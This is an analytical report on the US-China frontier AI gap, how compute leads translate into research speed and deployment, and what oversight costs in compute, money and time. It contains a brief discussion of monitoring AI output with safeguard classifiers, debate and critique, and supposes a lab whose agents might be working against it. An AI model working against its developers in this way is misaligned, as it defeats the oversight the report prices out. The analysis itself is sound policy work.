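p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI rescales the abilities so that every 200 points triple the odds of success. A lead of 460 points therefore multiplies the odds by about 12.5. How this looks in a score depends on how hard the tasks are:

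| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance of success | GPT-5.5's chance, with 12.5 times the odds | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 99.7% | 4 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 10% | 58% | 48 |

The difference in ability is the same in all three rows. An index made up mainly of tests that the best models nearly always pass will show a small gap, however far apart those models are on harder work. That gap also tends to shrink over time even if the difference in ability doesn't, because the leader's score has almost no room to rise and the follower's still does. A fall from 15 per cent to 6 therefore shows that Chinese models have improved on those tests, but not that they have gained on the frontier at the same rate.

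### Narrowing until the summer of 2026

The table uses Epoch AI's scores as of September 2026 to track the gap across successive leading Chinese models. For each one, it gives the difference in score from the best American model on the day the Chinese model came out, and the time since an American model first scored higher. It uses the central scores, without Epoch AI's allowance for near ties.

| Best Chinese model | Release | Points behind | Months behind |
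|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

DeepSeek-R1, the first Chinese reasoning model to come close to the American frontier, appeared only 34 days (1.1 months) after OpenAI's o1. But this estimate is uncertain. R1 scored between o1 and o1-mini, a weaker model that OpenAI released in September 2024. Counting from o1-mini would give a gap of 4.3 months. Epoch AI's earlier comparison, which used an older edition of the scores, never found a gap shorter than four months.

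American models then widened their lead for most of 2025. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November, but found it lagged behind the leading American ones. By 26 January 2026 the best Chinese model on the ECI was nine months behind. The next day Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, and the gap fell to less than six months.

Such jumps are normal, because the measured gap grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then drops suddenly. The figures in the table are all from release days, so they are the low points of this cycle. Kimi K3 cut the gap from 7.1 months to 4.4, but by the middle of August, with no better Chinese model on the index, the gap was back above five months.

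Between January and May 2026, the gap in the table shrank slightly in months but grew from 6.9 to 8.2 points. The US frontier had sped up, gaining points at a rate of about 18 a year between December and April, so each month of lag meant a larger difference in what the models could do than before.

Chinese models had caught up on some public rankings by midsummer. GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which models write software in many steps on their own. Kimi K3 beat both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. It also tied with GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's general text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published the following day, noted that American leaders had until then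 taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

Kimi K3 also narrowed the gap on the ECI by almost three months, but a gap of more than four months remained. Even in the results that Moonshot chose to publish, the model did not match the frontier. Of 35 benchmarks, it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

### Apparent widening in the autumn

In July, Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, just behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap looked much wider in the autumn, when Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47.

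Artificial Analysis revised the index in late October, so scores from July and November are not on the same scale. If a revision replaces easy tests with hard ones, scores fall and spread out even when no model has changed, for the reason shown in the table of probabilities. The 18-point difference is good evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro was well behind on the new version's tests, but it is no evidence of how much the gap had grown since July. Measuring that would require comparing the gap between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 with the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2, with all four models scored on the same version.

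Some of the real widening may also reflect when American labs released their models. In July, scaling01 suspected that the labs had already trained a much stronger generation and were holding it back, partly because of legal uncertainty about releasing models with dangerous abilities. If so, the public rankings understated the American lead in the summer, and the autumn releases revealed a lead that already existed.

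Separate evidence suggests that Chinese development slowed. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that new American limits on the use of overseas data centres and stronger defences against distillation had delayed flagship models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Moonshot, which usually leaves six months between major releases, expects to leave 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

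A longer interval between releases would greatly widen the measured gap. A lab that is 4.4 months behind on the day of a release will be 10.4 months behind just before its next one if the interval is six months, and 16.4 months behind if it is a year. The national gap would grow less because other Chinese labs release models in the meantime. In May, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max took the Chinese lead between two of Moonshot's releases.

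These reports concern delays and expectations, and nobody has yet published a careful estimate of the autumn gap in months. The ECI scores allow a rough upper limit. The US frontier passed Kimi K3's level on 5 March 2026, so if Chinese models had made no progress after July, the gap in early December would have been nine months, the same as the figure in Ahmed's headline. Kimi K3.1 Pro is presumably better than Kimi K3, which would make the true gap shorter.

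### What the measurements miss

Public comparisons date a model from its release, although its developer may have been using it for months by then. Let u be the delay between an American model's completion and its release, and c the same delay for a Chinese model. Then:

gap in development = gap between releases + u − c

Mythos Preview shows how large u can be. Anthropic employees had access to a version by 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April. Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model of about the same ability, followed on 9 June, three and a half months after the February date. The corresponding delay at Chinese labs is largely unknown. scaling01 thought American labs' more thorough safety testing could add about a month to the true gap.

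Such delays matter when the public judges whether oversight is reducing the US lead. A company that tests a finished model for two extra months before releasing it will seem to lose two months of its lead over China. But if its researchers use the model throughout those months, the company may lose very little.

Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. In DeepSeek's own results, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched American models that were two months old, but in CAISI's tests it matched one that was eight months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick ones that made the model look bad. Z.ai, also rating its own model, placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between two Anthropic models, one three weeks old and the other two months old.

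CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show a similar difference between public and private tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, the model scored 75 per cent against 81 for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating programs between programming languages, it scored 42 per cent against 78. One explanation is that the model may have been tuned to the public test. PortBench also seems to be harder for most models, and easy tests compress the differences between models. Epoch AI noted that open-weight models also do worse on private benchmarks, and warned that its own estimate of their lag was probably too low.

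The gap also varies by skill. Kimi K3 is at the frontier in writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which helps researchers run experiments quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall, but its cyber skills were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was then four months old.

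Kimi K3 did worse against the best American models in cyber tests than its general scores would suggest. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. The most capable models gained full control of the target program in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a second test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

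A government deciding how much of its lead to give up would care most about the gap in skills that are dangerous in themselves or that speed up AI research. For Kimi K3, the gap was almost zero on one important research skill but large on the cyber tests, a difference that a single average hides.

### A defensible range

For released models at the end of 2026, a reasonable estimate of the gap is four to nine months, with six or seven as a central guess. The lower end is roughly Kimi K3's gap on the day it was released, and the upper end assumes that China has made no progress since then. CAISI's estimates of six and eight months, which rely partly on private tests, fall within this range.

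Any single estimate of the lag has a large error. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. Matching the two ends of that interval to the US frontier gives lags of 7.1 and 2.8 months, before allowing for any error in the American scores. The choice of conversion method can change the estimate by another two or three months, and a strong Chinese model can shorten the lag by three months as soon as it is released. Unreleased American models and tuning to public tests probably make the true gap longer than the measured one, but nobody outside the labs knows by how much.

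## What a compute lead buys in research speed and deployment

A country can use extra AI chips to train larger models, speed up research, or run more copies of finished models in its economy and armed forces. Extra chips speed up research because they let a lab run more experiments at once and more AI systems that do part of its researchers' work. If the United States and China divide their chips in the same way, the American lead is equally large in all three uses. The United States can increase its lead in one use only by taking chips from another.

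*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates a proposed disclosure form with a hypothetical lab. The lab uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities R&D, 19 per cent for serving customers, 4 per cent for systems that check for misuse, and 4 per cent for other research such as safety. Another 7 per cent is idle. In a lab like this one, a compute lead would mostly go into research.

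### From training compute to months

Suppose effective compute grows by a factor g each year. A lead of R to one is then worth the time that growth takes to multiply effective compute by R:

lead in years = ln R / ln g

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, equated a tenfold compute lead with a time lead of one to two years. That implies an annual growth factor g of 10 if the lead is worth one year, or about 3.2 (the square root of 10) if it is worth two.

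Measured growth is at or above the top of that range. Effective compute grows partly because training runs get bigger and partly because algorithms get more efficient, and g is the product of the two rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, g would fall within Alexander's range only if the yearly change in training compute were somewhere between a halving and a two-thirds increase.

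Labs rarely publish the size of their training runs, so the supply of chips is the best-measured guide to how fast the runs can grow. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. A lab that devotes a constant share of its chips to its biggest run could enlarge that run at about the same rate, which would make g about 15.

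Actual training runs may have grown more slowly. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He wrote that the recent growth in capabilities had come mainly from algorithmic progress. If training runs had not grown at all, g would be 6.

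| Compute lead | Worth in months if g = 6 | Worth in months if g = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 (leading labs) | 8.4 | 5.6 |
| 9 to 1 (countries) | 14.7 | 9.7 |
| 10 to 1 (Alexander) | 15.4 | 10.2 |

A tenfold lead is therefore worth roughly 10 to 15 months, so one year is a better estimate than two. When g is 15, algorithms account for about two thirds of the growth on a logarithmic scale, which agrees with the guess in *My picture of the present in AI* that they account for 60 to 80 per cent of AI progress.

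The formula is least reliable when labs change how they train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet did almost equally well at predicting text after pretraining, the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains a model on the results of its attempts at tasks. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. A follower that learns a better method of reinforcement learning can pass a rival that spent far more on pretraining.

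The same compute ratio also translates into fewer months of lead when progress speeds up. If g doubled from 15 to 30, a lead of 3.5 to one would shrink from 5.6 months to 4.4. The leader's models would be just as far ahead in effective compute, but a one-month delay for safety testing would use up more of that lead.

### From research compute to speed

Research does not speed up in proportion to the compute behind it. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and people or AI systems working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. An exponent α below 1 captures this:

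speed ratio = R^α

Parrack estimated that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the research compute of a Chinese counterpart would do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. This implies that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute (the exponent is ln 1.9 / ln 3.5, or 0.51).

To match the Chinese lab's speed, the American lab would need 29 per cent (1/3.5) of its R&D compute. This figure does not depend on the exponent, because two labs with equal compute, equal models and equally good researchers should work at the same speed. The exponent determines how much of its former speed the American lab would give up, which is a little under half. Parrack also suggested that the American lab might keep twice the Chinese lab's R&D compute. That would take 57 per cent of its own, and by the same formula its research would still be about 1.4 times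 as fast as the Chinese lab's.

Other published estimates give exponents close to Parrack's. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, models software progress as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, according to *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, guesses in a note (2026) that overall R&D would double in speed if AI made researchers about 3.5 times as productive. This implies an exponent of 0.55 for labour, which leaves 0.45 for compute if the two add up to one.

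| Basis | Exponent for compute | Speed-up from 3.5 times the compute | Speed kept with 29% of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrack | 0.51 | 1.9 | 53% |
| Greenblatt's model | 0.45 | 1.76 | 57% |
| METR's guess | 0.45 | 1.75 | 57% |
| Speed proportional to compute | 1 | 3.5 | 29% |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because these are informed guesses by people who read each other's work, and they do not all measure the same thing. Greenblatt's 0.45 is for a lab that gets more compute while its research labour stays the same. Parrack assumes the lab also uses its extra chips to run more AI researchers, which increases labour. In Greenblatt's model, doubling both inputs doubles the speed, so if AI did all the research, the exponent for compute would be 1, before any loss from duplicated work. Parrack therefore expects a compute lead to be worth more as AI takes over more of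 the research.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough check on the exponent for labour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses Anthropic's suggestion that its Mythos model made technical staff about four times as productive. Anthropic also reported that its overall R&D had sped up by well under a factor of two. If both were true, the exponent for labour would be below 0.5 and the exponent for compute above 0.5. However, the Redwood post considers the fourfold figure very unlikely, and with a smaller gain the check barely constrains the exponent.

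How much a compute lead speeds up research also depends on whether researchers can make up for missing compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In its baseline model, labour and compute are substitutes, so a lab short of chips could compensate with more or better researchers. In a version that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two are complements, and a shortage of either limits what the other can contribute. It is unclear from the data which model is right.

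How easily labour can replace compute hardly matters for a small cut in research compute, but it does matter for a deep one. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes a finding that labour and capital in American manufacturing are moderate complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.7. If AI research were similar, and the inputs had Greenblatt's weights, a lab that kept 29 per cent of its research compute would keep 53 per cent of its speed, compared with 57 per cent in Greenblatt's model. A lab that kept only 5 per cent of its compute would keep about a sixth of its speed, compared with a quarter in his model.

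Recent experience at Anthropic suggests that compute matters a good deal to research speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as AP (2026) reported. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli replied that a lab has good reason to buy more compute when its researchers become more productive, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share to less than half. If Anthropic's research compute had grown 2.5-fold in the year, Greenblatt's formula would give a 1.5-fold speed-up from compute alone, leaving a 1.3-fold speed-up from everything else. Outsiders cannot easily check either account, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

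### Why nine times the compute gives a lead of only months

US models are only four to nine months ahead of China's, which might seem odd if the United States has about nine times as much compute. The gap was longest at the start of Epoch AI's record and has not grown steadily since, which might seem even odder.

The training formula explains part of this. When both countries' effective compute grows at the same rate, a constant ratio gives a constant lead in months. Even if the ratio rose from nine to eleven, the lead would grow by less than a month at a g of 15.

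Research speed makes the puzzle harder. If an American lab worked 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese lab that got no help from abroad, its lead would grow by almost six months a year. After three years, the lead would be well over a year longer than at the start, but the actual gap has not widened anything like that much.

Diminishing returns may be one reason. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a standard economic model of how ideas accumulate:

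dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the level of algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute spent on experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. The larger β is, the harder new ideas become to find as A rises, so the leader faces harder problems than the follower. If both countries' experiment compute grows at the same steady rate, the ratio between their efficiency levels and the follower's lag in months both eventually stop changing. The follower then reaches each level of efficiency when its experiment compute matches the amount the leader had when it reached that level.

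But the gap should then end up much longer than the one observed. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a Chinese lab with 1/3.5 of its American rival's compute needs 16 months to reach the rival's present amount. A lab with a ninth of the compute would need 29 months, which fits Parrack's description of the American compute advantage as a multiyear lead. A follower that had to discover everything for itself would trail by about that long.

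Now suppose new ideas reach China immediately. China then has the same algorithms as the leader and trails only because its training runs are smaller, so the training formula applies.

| Compute lead | Gap if every idea spreads at once | Gap if the follower works alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 | 5.6 months | 16 months |
| 9 to 1 | 9.7 months | 29 months |

The central estimate of the frontier gap, six or seven months, is close to the 5.6 months that the model gives for a 3.5-to-one compute lead when ideas spread freely. The close match is partly luck, since both growth rates are rough and the model leaves out the help that labs get from their own AI systems. But if ideas did not spread, the model would give a gap more than twice as long, and modest errors in the growth rates would not explain the difference. The spread of ideas therefore looks like the main reason why a large compute lead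 has produced a short lead in AI models.

Ideas can spread through published research, staff who change jobs, or theft. Alexander thought that most advances in either country soon reached the other in these ways, and saw no strong evidence that Chinese labs were using their compute more efficiently than American ones. Distillation can narrow the gap further, because a lab that copies an American model this way gets some of the benefit of the compute that went into it, as well as the ideas.

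Some ideas are worth less to a lab with fewer chips. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. In an invented example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. If that multiplier grew by the same percentage with each tenfold increase in run size, it would be about 13 per cent lower in a run 3.5 times smaller. The loss is small for any one idea, but it could add up over many ideas, which would lengthen China's lag.

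The way each country divides its compute is another possible explanation. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. It estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of what the big American cloud companies have and about as much as all the chips in China. If OpenAI had only 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese rival, the rival would have about 490,000 H100-equivalents. That would be over a quarter of the chips in China, unless the rival also rented some abroad.

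That would be a large share for one company in such a crowded field. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American companies at the frontier but dozens of Chinese ones building competitive models. If Chinese compute is spread more widely than American compute, the leading American labs could have more than 3.5 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, and the short gap would be harder to explain. However, Chinese labs can learn from each other's open-weight models, which partly makes up for the spread.

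American labs' research lead might also shrink if they spend a larger share of their compute on customers than Chinese labs do. If, hypothetically, an American lab put half its compute into R&D and a Chinese lab put in three quarters, a 3.5-to-one lead in total compute would become a lead of only 2.3 to one in research compute. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers use less than a fifth of the total, which is too little to make much difference.

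Chinese labs can keep up partly because recent training runs have been modest in size. RAND noted in 2025 that even American companies used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a country with much less could still train an occasional flagship model. Kaplan's figures support this. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. If the chips at Huawei's Horinger campus, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, ran at 30 per cent of their peak speed, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about seven weeks.

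China's compute shortage is more likely to affect the experiments labs use to work out what to put into such a run. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though recent gains came mostly from algorithms. Labs find better algorithms by testing ideas on large numbers of chips. Compute also attracts researchers. Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency that Chinese researchers come to American labs partly because they can use much more compute there.

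The frontier gap is therefore a poor measure of how fast American labs could make discoveries on their own. When ideas spread quickly, the gap stays short however much compute the leader has, and tighter security might lengthen it even if the leader added no compute.

### Running more AI systems

Parrack argues that a compute lead would still be useful if Chinese models became as good as American ones, because the United States could run about nine times as many copies as China, as workers in the economy or in the armed forces. RAND had made a similar argument in 2025, comparing AI systems to remote employees whose number depends on a country's compute. Parrack added that the United States could then have several AI defenders for each Chinese AI attacker.

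A nine-to-one lead in total compute could give the United States an even larger lead in deployment. If the United States had nine units of compute and China had one, and each put half a unit into R&D, the United States would have 8.5 units left for deployment and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. If three American labs each matched China's entire R&D compute, the ratio would still be 15 to one.

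The number of AI workers is less certain than the number of chips. Some of China's chips run finished models better than their H100-equivalent ratings indicate, and counting rented chips would reduce the American lead to five or six to one. American data centres also serve customers worldwide, so many of the extra AI workers would work for foreign firms.

The claim also depends heavily on the models being equally good. In the government cyber tests, for example, Kimi K3 never took full control of a target program, whereas the best models often did. Running nine copies of a model that cannot do a task may not get it done. If a slowdown allowed China to build the better model, having more American AI workers might do little to make up for it, particularly in cyber defence, where an attacker may need to find only one weakness.

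Others reply that China may be better at putting AI to use. Alexander thought China was most likely to lead in applications, because it already outdoes the United States in most advanced manufacturing and in building infrastructure. By his account, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips, and in the meantime it accepts weaker models and tries to get them into robots, drones and factories faster than America does. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* also says that China's advantage is practical knowledge of how to deploy technology at scale, from robotic arms and machine vision to logistics and care for the elderly.

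Some evidence supports this view, though much of it is indirect. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, reports that an American think tank found Chinese companies strong in AI for the physical world. Gul describes China as more concerned with practical uses and the United States with ambitious attempts at general intelligence. Gul's list of Chinese companies includes Meituan, a food-delivery firm. Its LongCat 2.0 model, trained entirely on Chinese chips, was among the three most used on the model marketplace OpenRouter within a month of its release. This shows how widely Chinese firms can build usable models, but not that Chinese factories get more out of them than American factories would.

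Chips and skill at using them both matter, and a country that leads in one can trail in the other. With a ninth of the compute, China would have to get nine times as much value from each chip to catch up in deployment. That seems unlikely for office work or software, where the AI runs in data centres and more chips mean more work done. It is more plausible in manufacturing, where a machine-vision system needs little compute but a lot of equipment and experience on the factory floor.

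The reply is therefore a stronger objection to Parrack's fallback than to spending on oversight. Testing and monitoring at a few frontier labs would do little to stop an American manufacturer from installing robots. A cap on capabilities R&D would free up chips for customers, but those chips would add little in industries where companies are short of engineers, machinery or the will to change how they work.

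## What oversight costs in compute, money and time

Oversight can require money and staff, extra computing for every model a developer trains or runs, a share of its research compute, or calendar time. A compute lead makes some of these easy to provide but barely helps with others.

| Form of cost | Example | Can extra chips pay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Money and staff | Hiring experts to test a model for dangerous abilities | Only where AI systems can do the experts' work |
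| Overhead on a model | A second model that checks every request for misuse | Yes |
| Share of R&D compute | Moving a quarter of a lab's chips to safety research | Yes, if the lab has enough chips left for its other research |
| Calendar delay | A 60-day wait before using a new model | No |

More chips cannot remove a delay when some of the work has to happen in sequence. Suppose a safety review includes s days of work that nobody can split up, such as people reading results and deciding what to test next. It also includes p days of computing that the lab can spread over more chips. With n times as many chips, the review takes:

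T = s + p / n

If reading and deciding (s) take 10 days and computing (p) takes 20, the review takes 30 days. Ten times the chips would cut it to 12 days, but no number of chips would cut it below 10. The lab could give some of the reading and deciding to AI systems, but it would then have to trust their judgement of a model that might be more capable than they are.

Extra chips cannot shorten a compulsory waiting period. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a lab register each new version of a model with an auditor and then use it only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because stronger models have faults that short tests easily miss, such as those that appear only when many agents work together or when one agent works for a long time. The wait would use up part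 of the leading country's frontier gap, and its extra chips could only speed up the rest of its research.

### The price of safety rules

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the cheapest kind of oversight. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated its cost from the budgets of two non-profits that already test models for dangerous abilities. He put METR's budget at $5 million a year and Apollo Research's at $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a company to do similar work at company salaries. Writing in 2025, he expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1 per cent. People at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1 per cent overall. He added another 1 per cent for possible later rules, such as outside audits and chip location checks.

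These costs are tiny when converted into time with the previous section's formula. A lab loses one or two days of its lead if it can afford 1 per cent less training compute, and three or four days if it can afford 2 per cent less.

Alexander's percentages depend on the assumed price of a training run. A run of 10^26 operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models needed, takes about 93 million chip-hours on H100s running at 30 per cent of their peak speed. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $185 million, and $25 million of testing would add more than an eighth. But to produce the model, a lab must also pay for researchers, experiments and earlier failed runs. The percentages are therefore more plausible as shares of a lab's whole research budget than of one run.

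Rohit Krishnan accepted most of Alexander's premises but rejected his way of counting. He argued in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that a company cannot separate safety work from everything else it does, and that having to coordinate with evaluators slows each round of improvement. His example was Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent. Krishnan thought it slowed the business by much more than that. He conceded that the lawyers also prevent harm, and that Facebook presumably thinks the slowdown worthwhile.

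The Facebook example makes the objection plausible, but Krishnan did not measure how much the lawyers slow the company down. A legal department also handles a much wider range of decisions than a rule about testing a few frontier models would cover. Alexander had already multiplied the direct cost by ten to allow for friction. The two writers disagree about whether ten is enough, and neither had data that could settle it.

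Krishnan's objection does expose a weakness in Alexander's method, which treats friction as a financial cost. If rules added 10 per cent to the cost of training, ten times Alexander's estimate, a lab would do smaller training runs and fall 13 to 19 days behind where it would otherwise have been, and it would stay about that far behind. But a lab that worked 10 per cent more slowly would lose more than five weeks in the first year and another five in the second. Even a slowdown of 2.5 per cent, the lawyers' share of Facebook's staff, would set a lab back about nine days a year.

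Krishnan also wondered whether the talented young people labs want to hire would tolerate more compliance work. A reader replied that the strong researchers they knew generally wanted to develop AI with some care, and that many had ended up at Anthropic. These are conflicting impressions, so it isn't clear that safety rules would drive talented people away from a lab.

### The overhead of checking models

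Oversight takes more compute when it covers everything a model does than when it is limited to a few tests before release. The hypothetical lab in the previous section uses 19 per cent of its compute to serve customers and 4 per cent to run *safeguard classifiers*, models that check for misuse. The classifiers therefore add about a fifth to the compute needed to serve customers. Larsen and Dean also show the lab after a shift away from research, with 51 per cent of its compute serving customers and 11 per cent running classifiers. The ratio is still about a fifth, as one would expect if each request needs its own check.

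The overhead depends on how much the lab checks and how costly each check is:

overhead = q × m

Here q is the share of the model's outputs that the lab checks, and m is the compute needed to check an output, divided by the compute needed to produce it. A small classifier with an m of 0.02 that checks every output adds 2 per cent to the compute used to produce the outputs. So does a full-sized model that redoes one answer in 50.

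Scalable oversight methods can have a much larger m. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. If each makes three speeches as long as the original answer, the speeches alone take about six times as much compute as the answer. Debating every answer would add about 600 per cent to the compute used to run the model, and debating one in a hundred would add 6 per cent.

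*AI-assisted critique*, in which a model lists the faults in a piece of work for a human reviewer, should need less compute. A critique half as long as the work adds about 50 per cent to the compute used for each piece checked. The reviewer still has to read both, so staff time may cost more than compute.

*Process supervision* means judging each step of a model's reasoning during training instead of only its final answer. A solution with 50 steps may need 50 judgements, which is expensive if people make them. But the lab pays for them only during training, not each time a customer asks a question.

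These examples use round numbers to show what drives the cost, not to estimate what a frontier lab would pay. The lab's cost would depend above all on q, the share of outputs that need an expensive check, which depends on how much the lab trusts its model. A lab that suspected its agents of working against it would have to check much more of their work, just when it wanted to use them for more of its research.

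The largest overhead could come from choosing a safer kind of model. For example, developers might give up forms of reasoning that people cannot read, even if these work better. The AI Futures Project considers the possibility that companies would agree to use algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. By the training formula, a tenfold loss of efficiency causes a delay of 10 to 15 months, which is as much time as a tenfold compute lead gains. Estimates of the alignment tax can differ so much because the term covers both this delay and Alexander's few days.

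### Moving compute out of capabilities research

A limit on capabilities R&D works only if outsiders can tell how a company uses its chips. Larsen and Dean's *verified compute allocation disclosures* are meant to make this possible. The company logs every job on its chips, recording who ran it and how many chip-hours it used. It then converts these hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimates how many chips were idle.

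AI systems and staff then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. Serving customers counts only if the company trains new models on the results. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects classed as non-capabilities work. An outside auditor checks the result. Larsen and Dean think auditors who took extra precautions could keep the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried hard to cheat.

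With the disclosures in place, a government or the companies themselves could cap the share of compute that goes to capabilities R&D. In the worked example, the lab cuts that share from 64 per cent to 19 per cent. About 32 of the 45 percentage points freed go to customers, and the rest go to misuse checks and research that does not advance capabilities. The lab's research slows, but it can earn more money, at least while customers want the extra computing. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a slightly tighter cap of 15 per cent, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

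Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, offers a simple model that helps to explain delays of this size. In Gan's scenario, a lab working at full speed takes 18 months to get from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts. Its total compute doubles every six months, and research speed grows with the square root of research compute, so halving research compute cuts speed to 71 per cent. AI models also speed up research as they improve. A lab with fewer research chips reaches a given capability once it has built up the same total research effort as a lab at full speed. With a constant share of compute for capabilities R&D, the time t in months satisfies:

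2^(t/12) − 1 = (2^1.5 − 1) / m, where m = √(new share / old share)

The table applies this formula to Larsen and Dean's lab, which starts at 64 per cent.

| Share of compute for capabilities R&D | Research speed with equal total compute and equal models | Months to the endpoint | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 100% | 18 | 0 |
| 43% | 82% | 20 | 2 |
| 32% | 71% | 22 | 4 |
| 19% | 54% | 25 | 7 |
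| 15% | 48% | 27 | 9 |
| 10% | 40% | 30 | 12 |
| 5% | 28% | 35 | 17 |

A 15 per cent cap roughly halves research speed, which by itself would stretch 18 months of research to 37. But the lab's compute grows, which cuts this to 27 months, because after a year 15 per cent of its chips provide almost as much compute as 64 per cent did at the start. The resulting nine-month delay is fairly close to Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year. Their cap could also start well before AI fully automated coding, which would add to the delay.

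The lower rows are less reliable, because deep cuts would cause longer delays than the table shows if researchers cannot easily make up for missing chips. Cheating would shorten the delays. If the 6 per cent error means six percentage points of a lab's total compute, a lab that reported using 15 per cent might be using 21 per cent, and the delay would fall from nine months to about seven.

### A minimum for safety research

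A government could instead require companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety. Gan notes that OpenAI pledged to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by 2023 to aligning superintelligence, over four years. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested a minimum that would start at about 5 per cent and rise to perhaps 25. The starting share is small enough that little harm would result if companies used all of it for capabilities, whether by mistake or deliberately.

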